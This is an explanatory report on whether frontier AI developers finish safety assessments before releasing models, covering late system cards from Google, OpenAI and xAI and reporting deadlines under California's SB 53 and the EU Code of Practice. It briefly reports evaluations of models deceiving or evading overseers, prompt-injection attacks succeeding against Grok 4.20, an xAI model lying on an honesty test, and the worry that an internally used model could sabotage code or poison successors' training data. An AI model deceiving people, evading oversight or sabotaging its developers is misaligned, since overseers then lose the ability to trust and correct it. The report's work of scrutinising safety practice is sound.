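# Verifiable evidence that safety assessments were completed before an AI model's release

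## What it means to show that an assessment came before a release

In a safety assessment, an AI developer checks whether a model could cause serious harm and whether its safeguards are good enough. Large developers say they finish this work before releasing a model to the public. Outsiders mostly have to take their word for it, because they usually get only a single report that the developer wrote, dated and posted on its own website. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, argued that whoever releases an AI system should have to prove that it performs as claimed. Part of that proof would be showing that the assessment came before the release, which requires more than a date on a document.

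### From tests to a decision

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or how often it answers requests for help with a weapon. A risk assessment is a judgement, based on evaluations and other evidence, of how likely and how severe harms from the model are. A model that scores high on a hacking test may still add little risk if attackers already have equally good tools.

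*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Good test scores alone would not be enough, because the argument has to explain why they imply that the risk is below that limit. Under the sketch, the developer must also write a new safety case once better prompting, tools or further training have improved the model beyond a stated margin.

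The system card, which some developers call a model card, is the public report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of the field, describes a report of this kind, covering capabilities and test results, as the typical final step before a system goes into use.

Developers' own staff write most of these documents, sometimes with help from outside testers. Buhl and colleagues describe a process for safety cases in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and it then goes to decision-makers such as the board or a regulator. Their next step depends on the company's framework, its published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises Meta's rule as not releasing a model rated "high" risk and stopping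 development of one rated "critical".

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the general pattern, which comes from older risk-management standards. The developer compares the risk with a limit it set earlier. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, repeating this until the risk falls within the limit or the developer abandons the release. In practice, however, the paper finds that developers often leave out the safety margin that would allow for weak testing or later gains in ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that release decisions rely partly on evaluations.

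### Three dates

Each release has three dates: when the developer finished the assessment, when it released the model, and when it published the report. Outsiders can see the release and the publication for themselves, but they have only the developer's statement of when the assessment was finished.

Suppose a developer finishes its assessment on 1 March, releases the model on 10 March and posts the system card on 2 April. The report is late, as Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was in 2025, but the assessment was on time. An outsider who knows only the last two dates cannot tell whether the card was delayed by legal review, because nobody treated it as urgent, or because staff still had tests to run after the release.

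Suppose the developer announces in January that it will launch a model on 10 March. Its staff finish the last test on the evening of 9 March, and it publishes the system card with the model. The public dates are in the right order, but nobody had time to act on the results.

To tell whether an assessment could have informed a release, outsiders would need to know when the developer decided to release the model. They rarely learn that date, so the release date serves as an imperfect substitute. An assessment that the developer finished after the release cannot have informed the decision, but one finished earlier may or may not have done so.

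"Finished" also needs a careful definition, because developers test again after adding safeguards and keep testing after release. The relevant date is when the developer completed the last version of the assessment that decision-makers could have read before deciding on the release. Later additions don't weaken the evidence as long as the developer dates them as later.

### Four claims in one

A developer that says "we assessed this model before release" is making four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

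1. The record of the assessment existed before the release.
2. The record concerns the model that the developer released.
3. The record is complete.
4. The decision-makers used it.

A notarized report can show that a record existed before a release without showing that the assessment covered the released model, included every result or influenced the decision to release. In a hypothetical case, a company's safety team signs a report on 2 April and leaves a sealed copy with a notary, and the company releases the model on 20 May. The team tested a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from March, and the company then trained the model for another six weeks, which made it much better at hacking. The team ran twelve tests but reported only the nine with reassuring results. The executives had set the launch date in February and never opened the report.

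Whether the decision-makers used the record is probably the hardest of these things to show from outside, because it depends on what they read and how much weight they gave it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. Meeting minutes would help, as would a release that the company visibly delayed or changed because of an assessment result.

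US environmental review had the same problem decades ago. Federal agencies have to write environmental impact statements on major projects, and in 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees these reviews, complained that the statement had "tended to become an end in itself". Agencies often produced the documents without linking what they had learned to what they decided.

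All four claims can also be true of an assessment that is too weak to settle anything. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a clean test result provides. A model that gives a harmful answer to one harmful prompt in 1,000 has about a 59% chance (0.999^520) of passing a 520-prompt test with no harmful answers. A model with a rate of one in 2,000 has about a 77% chance (0.9995^520). If those are the two possible rates, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model has the higher one by only 0.77, the ratio of the two chances. If the possible rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the same result multiplies the odds by about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. A modest test can therefore provide strong evidence about common harms but almost none about rare, catastrophic ones, even if its results are notarized.

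### Which release?

A release is the moment a developer first makes a model available to people outside the company for use rather than for testing. Models usually come out in stages. Staff use the model first, then selected outsiders try it, then a preview opens to some or all customers, then the model becomes generally available, and later the developer updates it. A company can therefore make its assessment look early by calling a later stage the release.

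OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, quote Anthropic's statement that staff "widely used" its Mythos model during the later stages of development. They worry that a model used to help build other models could plant flaws in code or poison its successors' training data if it had bad goals or if someone had tampered with it. On that view, an assessment that comes before the public release may still come months after the first real exposure to the risk. The assessment may also cover a different version from the one staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request.

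The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a state law known as SB 53, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access that a developer gives "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

| Stage | Does it count as "deploying" under California's definition? |
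|---|---|
| Staff use the model internally | No, since no third party has access |
| Outside testers evaluate it | No, if evaluation is the primary purpose |
| Customers use a preview | Yes, whatever label the developer puts on it |
| General availability | Yes |
| Later update | Yes, though whether it needs a fresh report depends on how far the model has changed |

The exclusion is sensible because, without it, giving a model to an independent laboratory for testing would count as deployment, and no outside test could come before deployment. But the word "primary" leaves some cases unclear. For example, a company might give fifty business customers early access, ask them for feedback and call them testers, even though they are already using the model in their own products.

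Other documents define these terms differently. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 uses "deployment" to mean putting a finished system into use, including by the developer's own staff, and "model release" to mean making the trained model available for others to use, study or build on. A statement that tests took place "before deployment" therefore means little unless the reader knows which stage the writer meant. Releasing a model in stages does have a safety advantage, because an assessment that comes too late for a limited preview can still inform the decision to open the model to everyone, provided that the developer treats this as a real decision.

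### Why the order matters

Whether staff write up an evaluation before or after the release decision affects how they judge the score, though not the score itself. Before the decision, they can still recommend against release, but anyone who concludes afterwards that the model should not have been released is telling colleagues that they have already made a serious mistake.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports a relevant experiment in which 325 people gave their views on four political questions, including capital punishment. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating a position and others afterwards. Some believed their answers were anonymous, while others expected to defend their position to another participant in a recorded conversation. Scorers graded the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for how well the participants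 had recognised and weighed competing considerations.

Among people who expected to face someone whose views they did not know, thoughts averaged 2.05 before the commitment and 1.39 after it. Among the anonymous participants, the averages were 1.56 and 1.64, which is no real difference. Taking a position made people's thinking more one-sided only when they then had to defend it.

A developer that releases first and reports later is in a similar position, because it has already made a public decision and now faces critical readers. The analogy is loose, since the experiment used short notes on political opinions, while a safety team has weeks, data and colleagues. The people who write an assessment often didn't make the decision to release, which could weaken the effect, though perhaps not by much if their bosses made it. Accountability can also help. In *Structuring Accountability Systems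 in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers review research in which it improved people's probability estimates, alongside research in which it made them more defensive. The experiment gives a reason to expect pressure to defend the release, but it doesn't measure how strong that pressure is inside an AI company.

The US rules in *Part 1502: Environmental Impact Statement* required agencies to prepare a statement early enough to contribute to the decision, so that it "will not be used to rationalize or justify decisions already made".

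The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had been flying for 30 years when work on its safety case began in 2001. The work took four years and cost more than £400,000. In September 2006, eighteen months after it ended, a Nimrod was lost to a fire. The official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*, blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway". A longer extract in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* adds that the task had become a "tick-box" exercise, and that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk. The safety case was finished well before the accident, so its date was not the problem, though it came decades after the decision to fly. *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech by the review's author on the website of the Judiciary of England and Wales, also lists an ageing fleet,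 funding cuts and the outsourcing of the safety case as causes.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think that safety cases for AI risk becoming what safety engineers call "paper safety", because most proposals have the developer justify a model after building it. They point out that an aeroplane is safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout its design, not because the test planes didn't crash. If they are right, finishing the assessment before release is a weak requirement, because by then the developer has paid for the training run, may have promised the model to customers, and is already under pressure to justify it.

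Dating the plan as well as the report would ease some of that pressure. Many psychologists now preregister their experiments by fixing their hypotheses and methods in a time-stamped plan before they collect data. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains that this leaves them less room to adjust the analysis afterwards. An AI developer could likewise time-stamp its list of tests, and the scores that would stop a release, before testing begins. An outsider who later saw the plan and the report could check whether the report left out any planned tests.

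## Late, missing and disputed safety reports

Between May 2024 and April 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI released at least five models before publishing their system cards, and OpenAI released another model without publishing a card. Late assessments are much harder to identify than late reports because developers rarely date their tests.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, with no system card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The authors' magazine, Fortune, asked Google about safety testing. On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, replied that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson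 mentioned development evaluations, which track a model during and after training, and assurance evaluations, which staff outside the development team run to inform release decisions. That same week, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because the release was experimental, and that it would publish one once the model was generally available.

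The first edition of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release, while Google was still calling the model a preview. In it, Google stated that tests "were held prior to release to improve the model and inform decision-making". The company gave results for five automated safety tests, but none for the tests it listed under its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for severe risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

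*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank. Google may not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even by mid-April. Or it may have finished, but had a new policy of withholding results until the model was open to all users. Outsiders had only Google's own statement to go on. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its pledges "inaccurate" and said that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family".

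### What Google changed in the May card

The file at Google's official address is a later edition of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May. A third-party website hosts a copy of the April edition, so any comparison of the two editions depends on that copy being accurate.

Google dropped its April promise to keep publishing reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. It also added a long section of dangerous-capability results to the card, which grew from seven pages to 17. In effect, this section was the report that Google had described as "coming soon".

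The new section covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; the automation of AI research; and a model's ability to deceive or evade overseers. In each area, Google sets "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It also sets lower alert thresholds as early warnings. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels but crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. In response, it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards.

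These results must have first appeared between the April and May editions of the card. In the May card, Google notes that it corrected a chart of the AI-research results and updated the deception scores, but the April card contains neither the chart nor the scores. So the public first saw the severe-risk results between 22 and 45 days after release.

Google also removed the words "prior to release" from its description of the tests. In the May card, Google says only that it conducted them "to help improve the model and inform decision-making". The change may be only editorial, since the May card also covers a second version of the model and Google kept its statement that an internal council had reviewed test data and made the release decisions. But the official file does not contain the explicit claim about timing that Google made in April.

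Some scores also changed between the two cards, although they are for the same March version of the model. Both cards compare it with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. A fall in violations is an improvement, as is a rise in the other two measures.

| Automated test | April card | May card |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, text | −3.6% | −7.0% |
| Safety violations, several languages | −2.1% | −2.14% |
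| Safety violations, questions about images | −4.2% | −0.8% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.70% | +5.7% |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.60% | +4.3% |

Google DeepMind explained that it had computed the new scores with improved tests, so readers should not compare them directly with those in earlier cards. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot tell which set of scores, if either, the council saw in March.

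Another possibility, which Bankston did not raise, is that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro after the general safety tests and ran the severe-risk tests later. This would have been consistent with its method. Google sets its alert thresholds low enough that, if one model stays under them, it assumes that models built before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical levels. It wrote in the May card that its evaluations of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach those levels. However, in the April card Google listed the severe-risk tests among those held before release. If the tests did run later, Google learned only after the public had started using the model that it had crossed a cyber alert threshold.

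Google certainly used this kind of reasoning for the second version, which has 6 May in its name. Google repeated some of the cyber tests on it and relied on the March model's results for the other three areas. The updated card is dated 9 May.

### The June report and the August letter

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro generally available on 17 June 2025. A longer report appeared in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), about three months after the first public release. Google DeepMind's official list, *Model cards*, now gives 27 June 2025 as the "updated" date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gives neither of the earlier dates, so someone who consulted only the list could not tell that the first card came out in April.

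In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its international safety pledges. They objected to the delay in safety reporting and to the lack of detail on outside testing. They asked Google to define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a set timeline. They also asked it to name the governments and independent groups that had tested each model, with the exact dates of the tests. Those dates would have largely settled whether the assessment came before release.

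Google replied that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". This was new, because in April the company had not answered when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the institute had tested the model. But the statement Nolan quotes contains no dates. By the end of August, outsiders knew that Google's card was 22 days late and that its severe-risk results came even later. Google had also said that its tests preceded the release, but outsiders could not independently check this.

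### OpenAI's Deep Research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its most expensive individual plan. It published the system card 23 days later, on 25 February, as it extended the tool to more customers. OpenAI stated in the card that it had carried out safety tests and internal reviews before the launch. It also described additional testing of the risks of web browsing but gave no date for it. Nolan and Kahn treat the case as a failure to publish on time. The public dates support that view, but they don't show that OpenAI assessed the tool late.

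OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It told reporters that the model was "not a frontier model", because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem step by step before answering, beat it on many benchmarks. The argument has some force, since a weaker model is less likely to fail severe-risk tests that a stronger one has passed. But OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, with their safety report, two days after GPT-4.1, so when GPT-4.1 came out the public had no report on the models that supposedly made a separate one unnecessary.

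Kahn and Nolan add that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests had found that GPT-4o posed certain risks, though below the level at which the company would have withheld it. Kahn and Nolan wrote that it was unknown whether GPT-4.1 exceeded that level. OpenAI's explanation covered why it did not need to publish a report, not whether it had tested the model, so outsiders know the report was missing but can't say much about the assessment.

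### xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.20

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days later, but xAI labels that date "last updated", so there may have been an earlier version. A week after the launch, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, wrote on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not yet published the results.

xAI does not state in the card that it ran the tests before release. It reports results for the versions "now available to our customers" and describes the safeguards in place "as of this writing". The timing matters because Grok 4 scored between 60% and 71% on the text questions of a virology test on which human experts score 22.1%. xAI wrote that it had deployed filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons because of the model's strong knowledge in those fields. It did not say when it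 switched them on, so a reader cannot tell whether they were in place on 9 July.

A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, stated that the company had evaluated the model's behaviour "prior to release". The Grok 4 card doesn't include that phrase. xAI could have left it out because it would have been untrue, but the omission could just as well be an accident of drafting.

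xAI issued its system card for Grok 4.20 after it had released the model. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April 2026 and says the model is already available to the public through xAI's apps. It gives no launch date, so the card alone does not show how late it was.

xAI wrote that it had evaluated the model's safety throughout training and had given outside testers an early snapshot. The scores it published, however, are for the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise. Tests during training obviously came before the release. The tests on the final checkpoint could have run at any time up to 7 April, and the outside testers had worked on an earlier version.

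Several of those final scores look worse than Grok 4's. On AgentHarm, which gives a model plainly malicious tasks, Grok 4.20 complied 30% of the time, compared with 14% in the Grok 4 card. Attacks that hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. xAI may have run the tests under different settings, and Grok 4.20 did better on other measures, such as honesty. Anyone deciding whether to release the model would want these results first, but the Grok 4.20 card does not show whether anyone had them.

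### Gemini 3.5 and Gemini 4

Google's record on dates improved after 2025, at least according to its own list. Google DeepMind dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day the model was released, and an outsider may have had the card before then. An anonymous uploader posted a copy of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) with a note that Google had published the file and then taken it down, and that the release version would replace it "in a few hours". If the note is accurate, Google's mistake produced better evidence of timing than any of its statements about Gemini 2.5 Pro, although this is evidence about the card and not about the tests behind it.

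Google also wrote a separate, fuller report on that model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It does not seem to have written one for Gemini 3.5. As of July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, which collects the company's full safety reports, listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report.

Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller and faster model, generally available on 19 May 2026 without a preview stage, as Willison (2026) noted that day in *Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Google stated in its launch post, *Gemini 3.5*, that it had followed its Frontier Safety Framework.

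Accounts conflict on whether Google had published a model card by the day of release. *Model Drop*, from the small newsletter handyai, reported that it had not, but Google DeepMind lists the card as "updated" on 19 May, the day of release. The newsletter's passage may not be very reliable, because its writer also complained that Google had not disclosed its "Preparedness Framework" ratings, and that framework is OpenAI's. Or the writer may have looked before the card went up.

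Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) gives only the month, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. A web link in the card contains a tag from Google's analytics software, with an encoded time of 16:24 UTC on 15 May 2026. This suggests that somebody was working on the text in the days before the launch, which fits Google's date better than the newsletter's account. The evidence is weak, because someone could have pasted an old link into the card later.

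The card's section on severe risks relies mostly on earlier tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's most capable model at the time. Google judged that Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no material increase in the relevant abilities and concluded that it was unlikely to reach any critical level. Google ran extra tests only on cyberattacks, where earlier models in the series had crossed the alert threshold. For details, the card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026).

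Google argued again in July, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), that nothing material had changed. By then, this was harder to accept without seeing the evidence. Google reported that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a test of long programming tasks, the scores were 49% and 12%. These results are relevant because Google's framework covers the automation of AI research. Google doesn't use these benchmarks to set its critical levels, and it may well have checked properly whether anything material had changed. But readers see only its conclusion, next to a table that shows large gains.

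Gemini 3.5 Pro, the larger model in the series, has no card on Google's list. Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that the company's flagship Pro model was still subject to repeated delays on 3 September 2026. On 1 October, Reuters reported that Google was giving Gemini 4 to selected cybersecurity partners, with no date for a public release (*Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*, The Express Tribune, 2026). Google's list gives 13 October as the "updated" date for its Gemini 4 Argon card. Whether that card was late depends on whether the partners were using the model or testing it, and on whether Google had published an earlier edition of the card.

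### Disputes about the assessment itself

In a few cases people inside a company, or a regulator, have challenged the assessment and not just the date of the report.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company's leaders had set the launch date in advance and that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush their tests. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the team responsible for severe risks said the team had completed its tests in one week and that this was enough time, but conceded that the schedule had been "squeezed". OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

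According to these accounts, the severe-risk tests came before the release but could hardly have changed it. OpenAI did not publish the system card until 8 August, 87 days after the release. Unlike most system cards, it gives dates for the outside testers' work, which ran from early March to late June. Some of that testing therefore took place after the release, but OpenAI had not yet launched the model's new voice features, which were a large part of what the testers were examining.

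The disputes over OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review major releases in advance, concern whether releases had its approval or needed its review. In *The Optimist* (2025), her book about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Keach Hagey writes that Altman told the company's directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three contested features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reports that in 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied saying so.

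OpenAI responded publicly to the wider dispute in March 2024 with a summary of an outside law firm's review. The firm concluded that the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 had not acted out of concern about product safety. That finding does not establish what the safety board had approved, or when. Dated records of the safety board's decisions would, but even a director had to ask for them.

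Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tried out GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this, but later confirmed that small trials in late 2022 had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. This is the clearest admission by a company that the public used a model without a prior safety review, although Microsoft may still have tested the model beforehand.

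The case of Snap's chatbot, My AI, is different because a regulator could demand the documents. UK data protection law requires a company to assess the risks to people's privacy before using their data in high-risk ways. Snap launched My AI to paying UK subscribers in February 2023 and to all UK users in April. In October, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data regulator, provisionally found that Snap's pre-launch assessment did not deal adequately with the risks, particularly to children aged 13 to 17. Snap replied that My AI had gone through a "robust legal and privacy review" before release. The company revised its assessment, and in May 2024 the regulator closed the case, satisfied that the revised assessment complied with the law.

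Snap had a risk assessment before launch, so it would have passed a check that looked only at timing. But the version that satisfied the regulator came only after the product had been in use for months. The regulator could establish this because it could read the successive versions, which no outsider could do in the other cases.

### Counting the cases

The reports for GPT-4o, Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 were late, and GPT-4.1 had no report. Gemini 4's report would also be late if its cybersecurity partners were already using the model and its card first appeared on 13 October.

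Microsoft's trials in India are the only case in which a company has admitted skipping a safety review. If Hagey's account is right, GPT-4's features and GPT-4 Turbo are two more cases of skipped reviews. Snap did its assessment on time, but the regulator accepted only a later version. For the five late reports and GPT-4.1, the public record does not show whether the developer assessed the model before releasing it.

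| Case | Release | Report or record | Company's explanation | What outsiders could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trials in Bing | Late 2022 | No prior review by the safety board | Denied, then confirmed | What other tests came first |
| GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | Disputed approvals | Law firm found that safety concerns did not cause Altman's dismissal | What the safety board approved, and when |
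| Snap's My AI | February 2023 | Assessed before launch; later version accepted in May 2024 | Robust review before launch | Little, since the regulator saw the documents |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Card on 8 August 2024 | No corners cut | Whether a bad result could have moved the launch |
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | Card on 25 February 2025 | Tests preceded launch | When each test ran |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Card on 16 April; severe-risk results by 9 May; longer report in late June | Tests preceded release; model was experimental | When the severe-risk tests ran |
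| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No card | "Not a frontier model" | Which severe-risk tests OpenAI ran |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August 2025 | Adviser said that xAI had run tests | Whether tests and filters preceded launch |
| Grok 4.20 | Before 7 April 2026 | Card dated 7 April 2026 | Tests ran throughout training | When xAI tested the final checkpoint |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | Card listed for the same day; no full report listed as of July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's results cover it | How Google ruled out material gains |
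| Gemini 4 | About 1 October 2026, to selected partners | Card listed for 13 October 2026 | None found | Whether partners were users or testers |

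## Duties to publish or file a report by the day of release

In 2024 and 2025, no law set a deadline for these reports, so developers that published them late broke promises at most. California law has set a deadline since 1 January 2026, and New York law will set one from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers that sign a code of practice agree to file a report with a regulator by the day they put a model on the market.

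### Pledges without a deadline

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, pledged at the White House to test their systems before release and to publish reports on significant new models, covering the safety evaluations they had run. The pledges set a deadline for the tests but not for the reports, so a company could test a model in March, release it in April and report in July without breaking its pledge.

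Sixteen companies made the next pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The companies promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model, to publish a framework, and to be open about how they applied it, with exceptions for sensitive information. Again, they set no date for the report on an individual model, so the UK lawmakers who accused Google of breaking its pledges over Gemini 2.5 Pro had to ask it to adopt a timeline.

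The frameworks themselves were due by February 2025. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI's first draft was mostly placeholders and that a fuller version came six months after the deadline. Its author, Gallagher, writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises. In the fuller version, xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding, and nobody had the power to overrule the company.

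### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a "transparency report" on its website no later than the moment it deploys a new frontier model. The same deadline applies when it deploys an existing model that it has "substantially modified". A system card counts as the report if it contains the required information.

A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it, including its release date and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident, such as an AI-run cyberattack, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,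 or more than $1 billion in damage.

This definition would have changed the argument over whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model. Under SB 53, that depends on computing power, regardless of how the model compares with others from the same company. But outsiders rarely know how much computing power a developer used. The legislature has told California's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review of the definitions, whether outsiders can check who is covered.

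xAI's late card for Grok 4.20 may be a breach. If the model is above the computing threshold, and xAI first offered it after 1 January without publishing the required summaries, the company missed the legal deadline. The date on the card can't settle this, because xAI may have posted an earlier edition or put the information somewhere else on its site.

SB 53 sets a deadline for the report, and only indirectly for the assessment. No clause requires a developer to date its tests. But a large developer must have and follow a framework that describes how it reviews assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. If the framework puts the assessment before that decision, assessing the model afterwards is a violation. The law also lets a developer publish the report "concurrently" with the model's release, which can leave outsiders no time to read it first.

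The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how the developer manages it. A company could therefore face a penalty just for falsely writing that it ran its severe-risk tests before release. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and that the developer made in good faith. A company that misremembered the date of one test might avoid a penalty under this exception. A company would have more trouble relying on it if its own logs showed that all the tests ran a month after launch.

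The raw test records that would show when each test ran might no longer exist. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its report but requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years. It has no similar rule for raw test records.

The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Watchdogs and customers can only complain. Employees who work on severe risks are the most likely to know when the tests ran, and they can report a violation to the attorney general without the company being allowed to retaliate.

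Developers write the frameworks that bind them, so they can also decide how much there is to report. Gallagher writes that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework that has risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and kept its more detailed policy as a voluntary one. Gallagher concludes that the law leaves developers to write their own standards and check their own compliance. Gallagher also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers this flexibility a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to settle on the best rules. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted California's rules to go beyond reporting.

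New York's RAISE Act places a similar duty on large developers from 1 January 2027. Neither state's law is secure, because in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, the White House did not propose replacing them with a federal requirement for frameworks or independent checks.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which they can choose to meet by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code's chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, agree to complete a full risk assessment and write a Model Report before placing a model on the market. They also agree to give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, access to the report "by the time they place a model on the market".

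A Model Report has to contain far more than a Californian transparency report. The developer must describe the versions it is releasing and give all evaluation results relevant to severe risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. If truthful, a Model Report would help to show that the assessment covered the released model, was complete, and was used by decision-makers. The public may see little of this, because signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

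Measure 7.7 of the Code lets a developer deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have missed that limit, usually three weeks, by one day. The developer must still send an interim report without delay. This report must justify why the risks are acceptable, describe how the developer decided to proceed, and cover any material changes the model brings to the wider risk landscape. It need not include the evaluation results or the outside evaluators' reports.

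The developer may deliver the full report up to three weeks late but must have written it before putting the model on the market. Until the report arrives, the AI Office has the developer's conclusion without the results behind it. Once it arrives, the office can't tell from the document alone whether the developer finished it before the launch.

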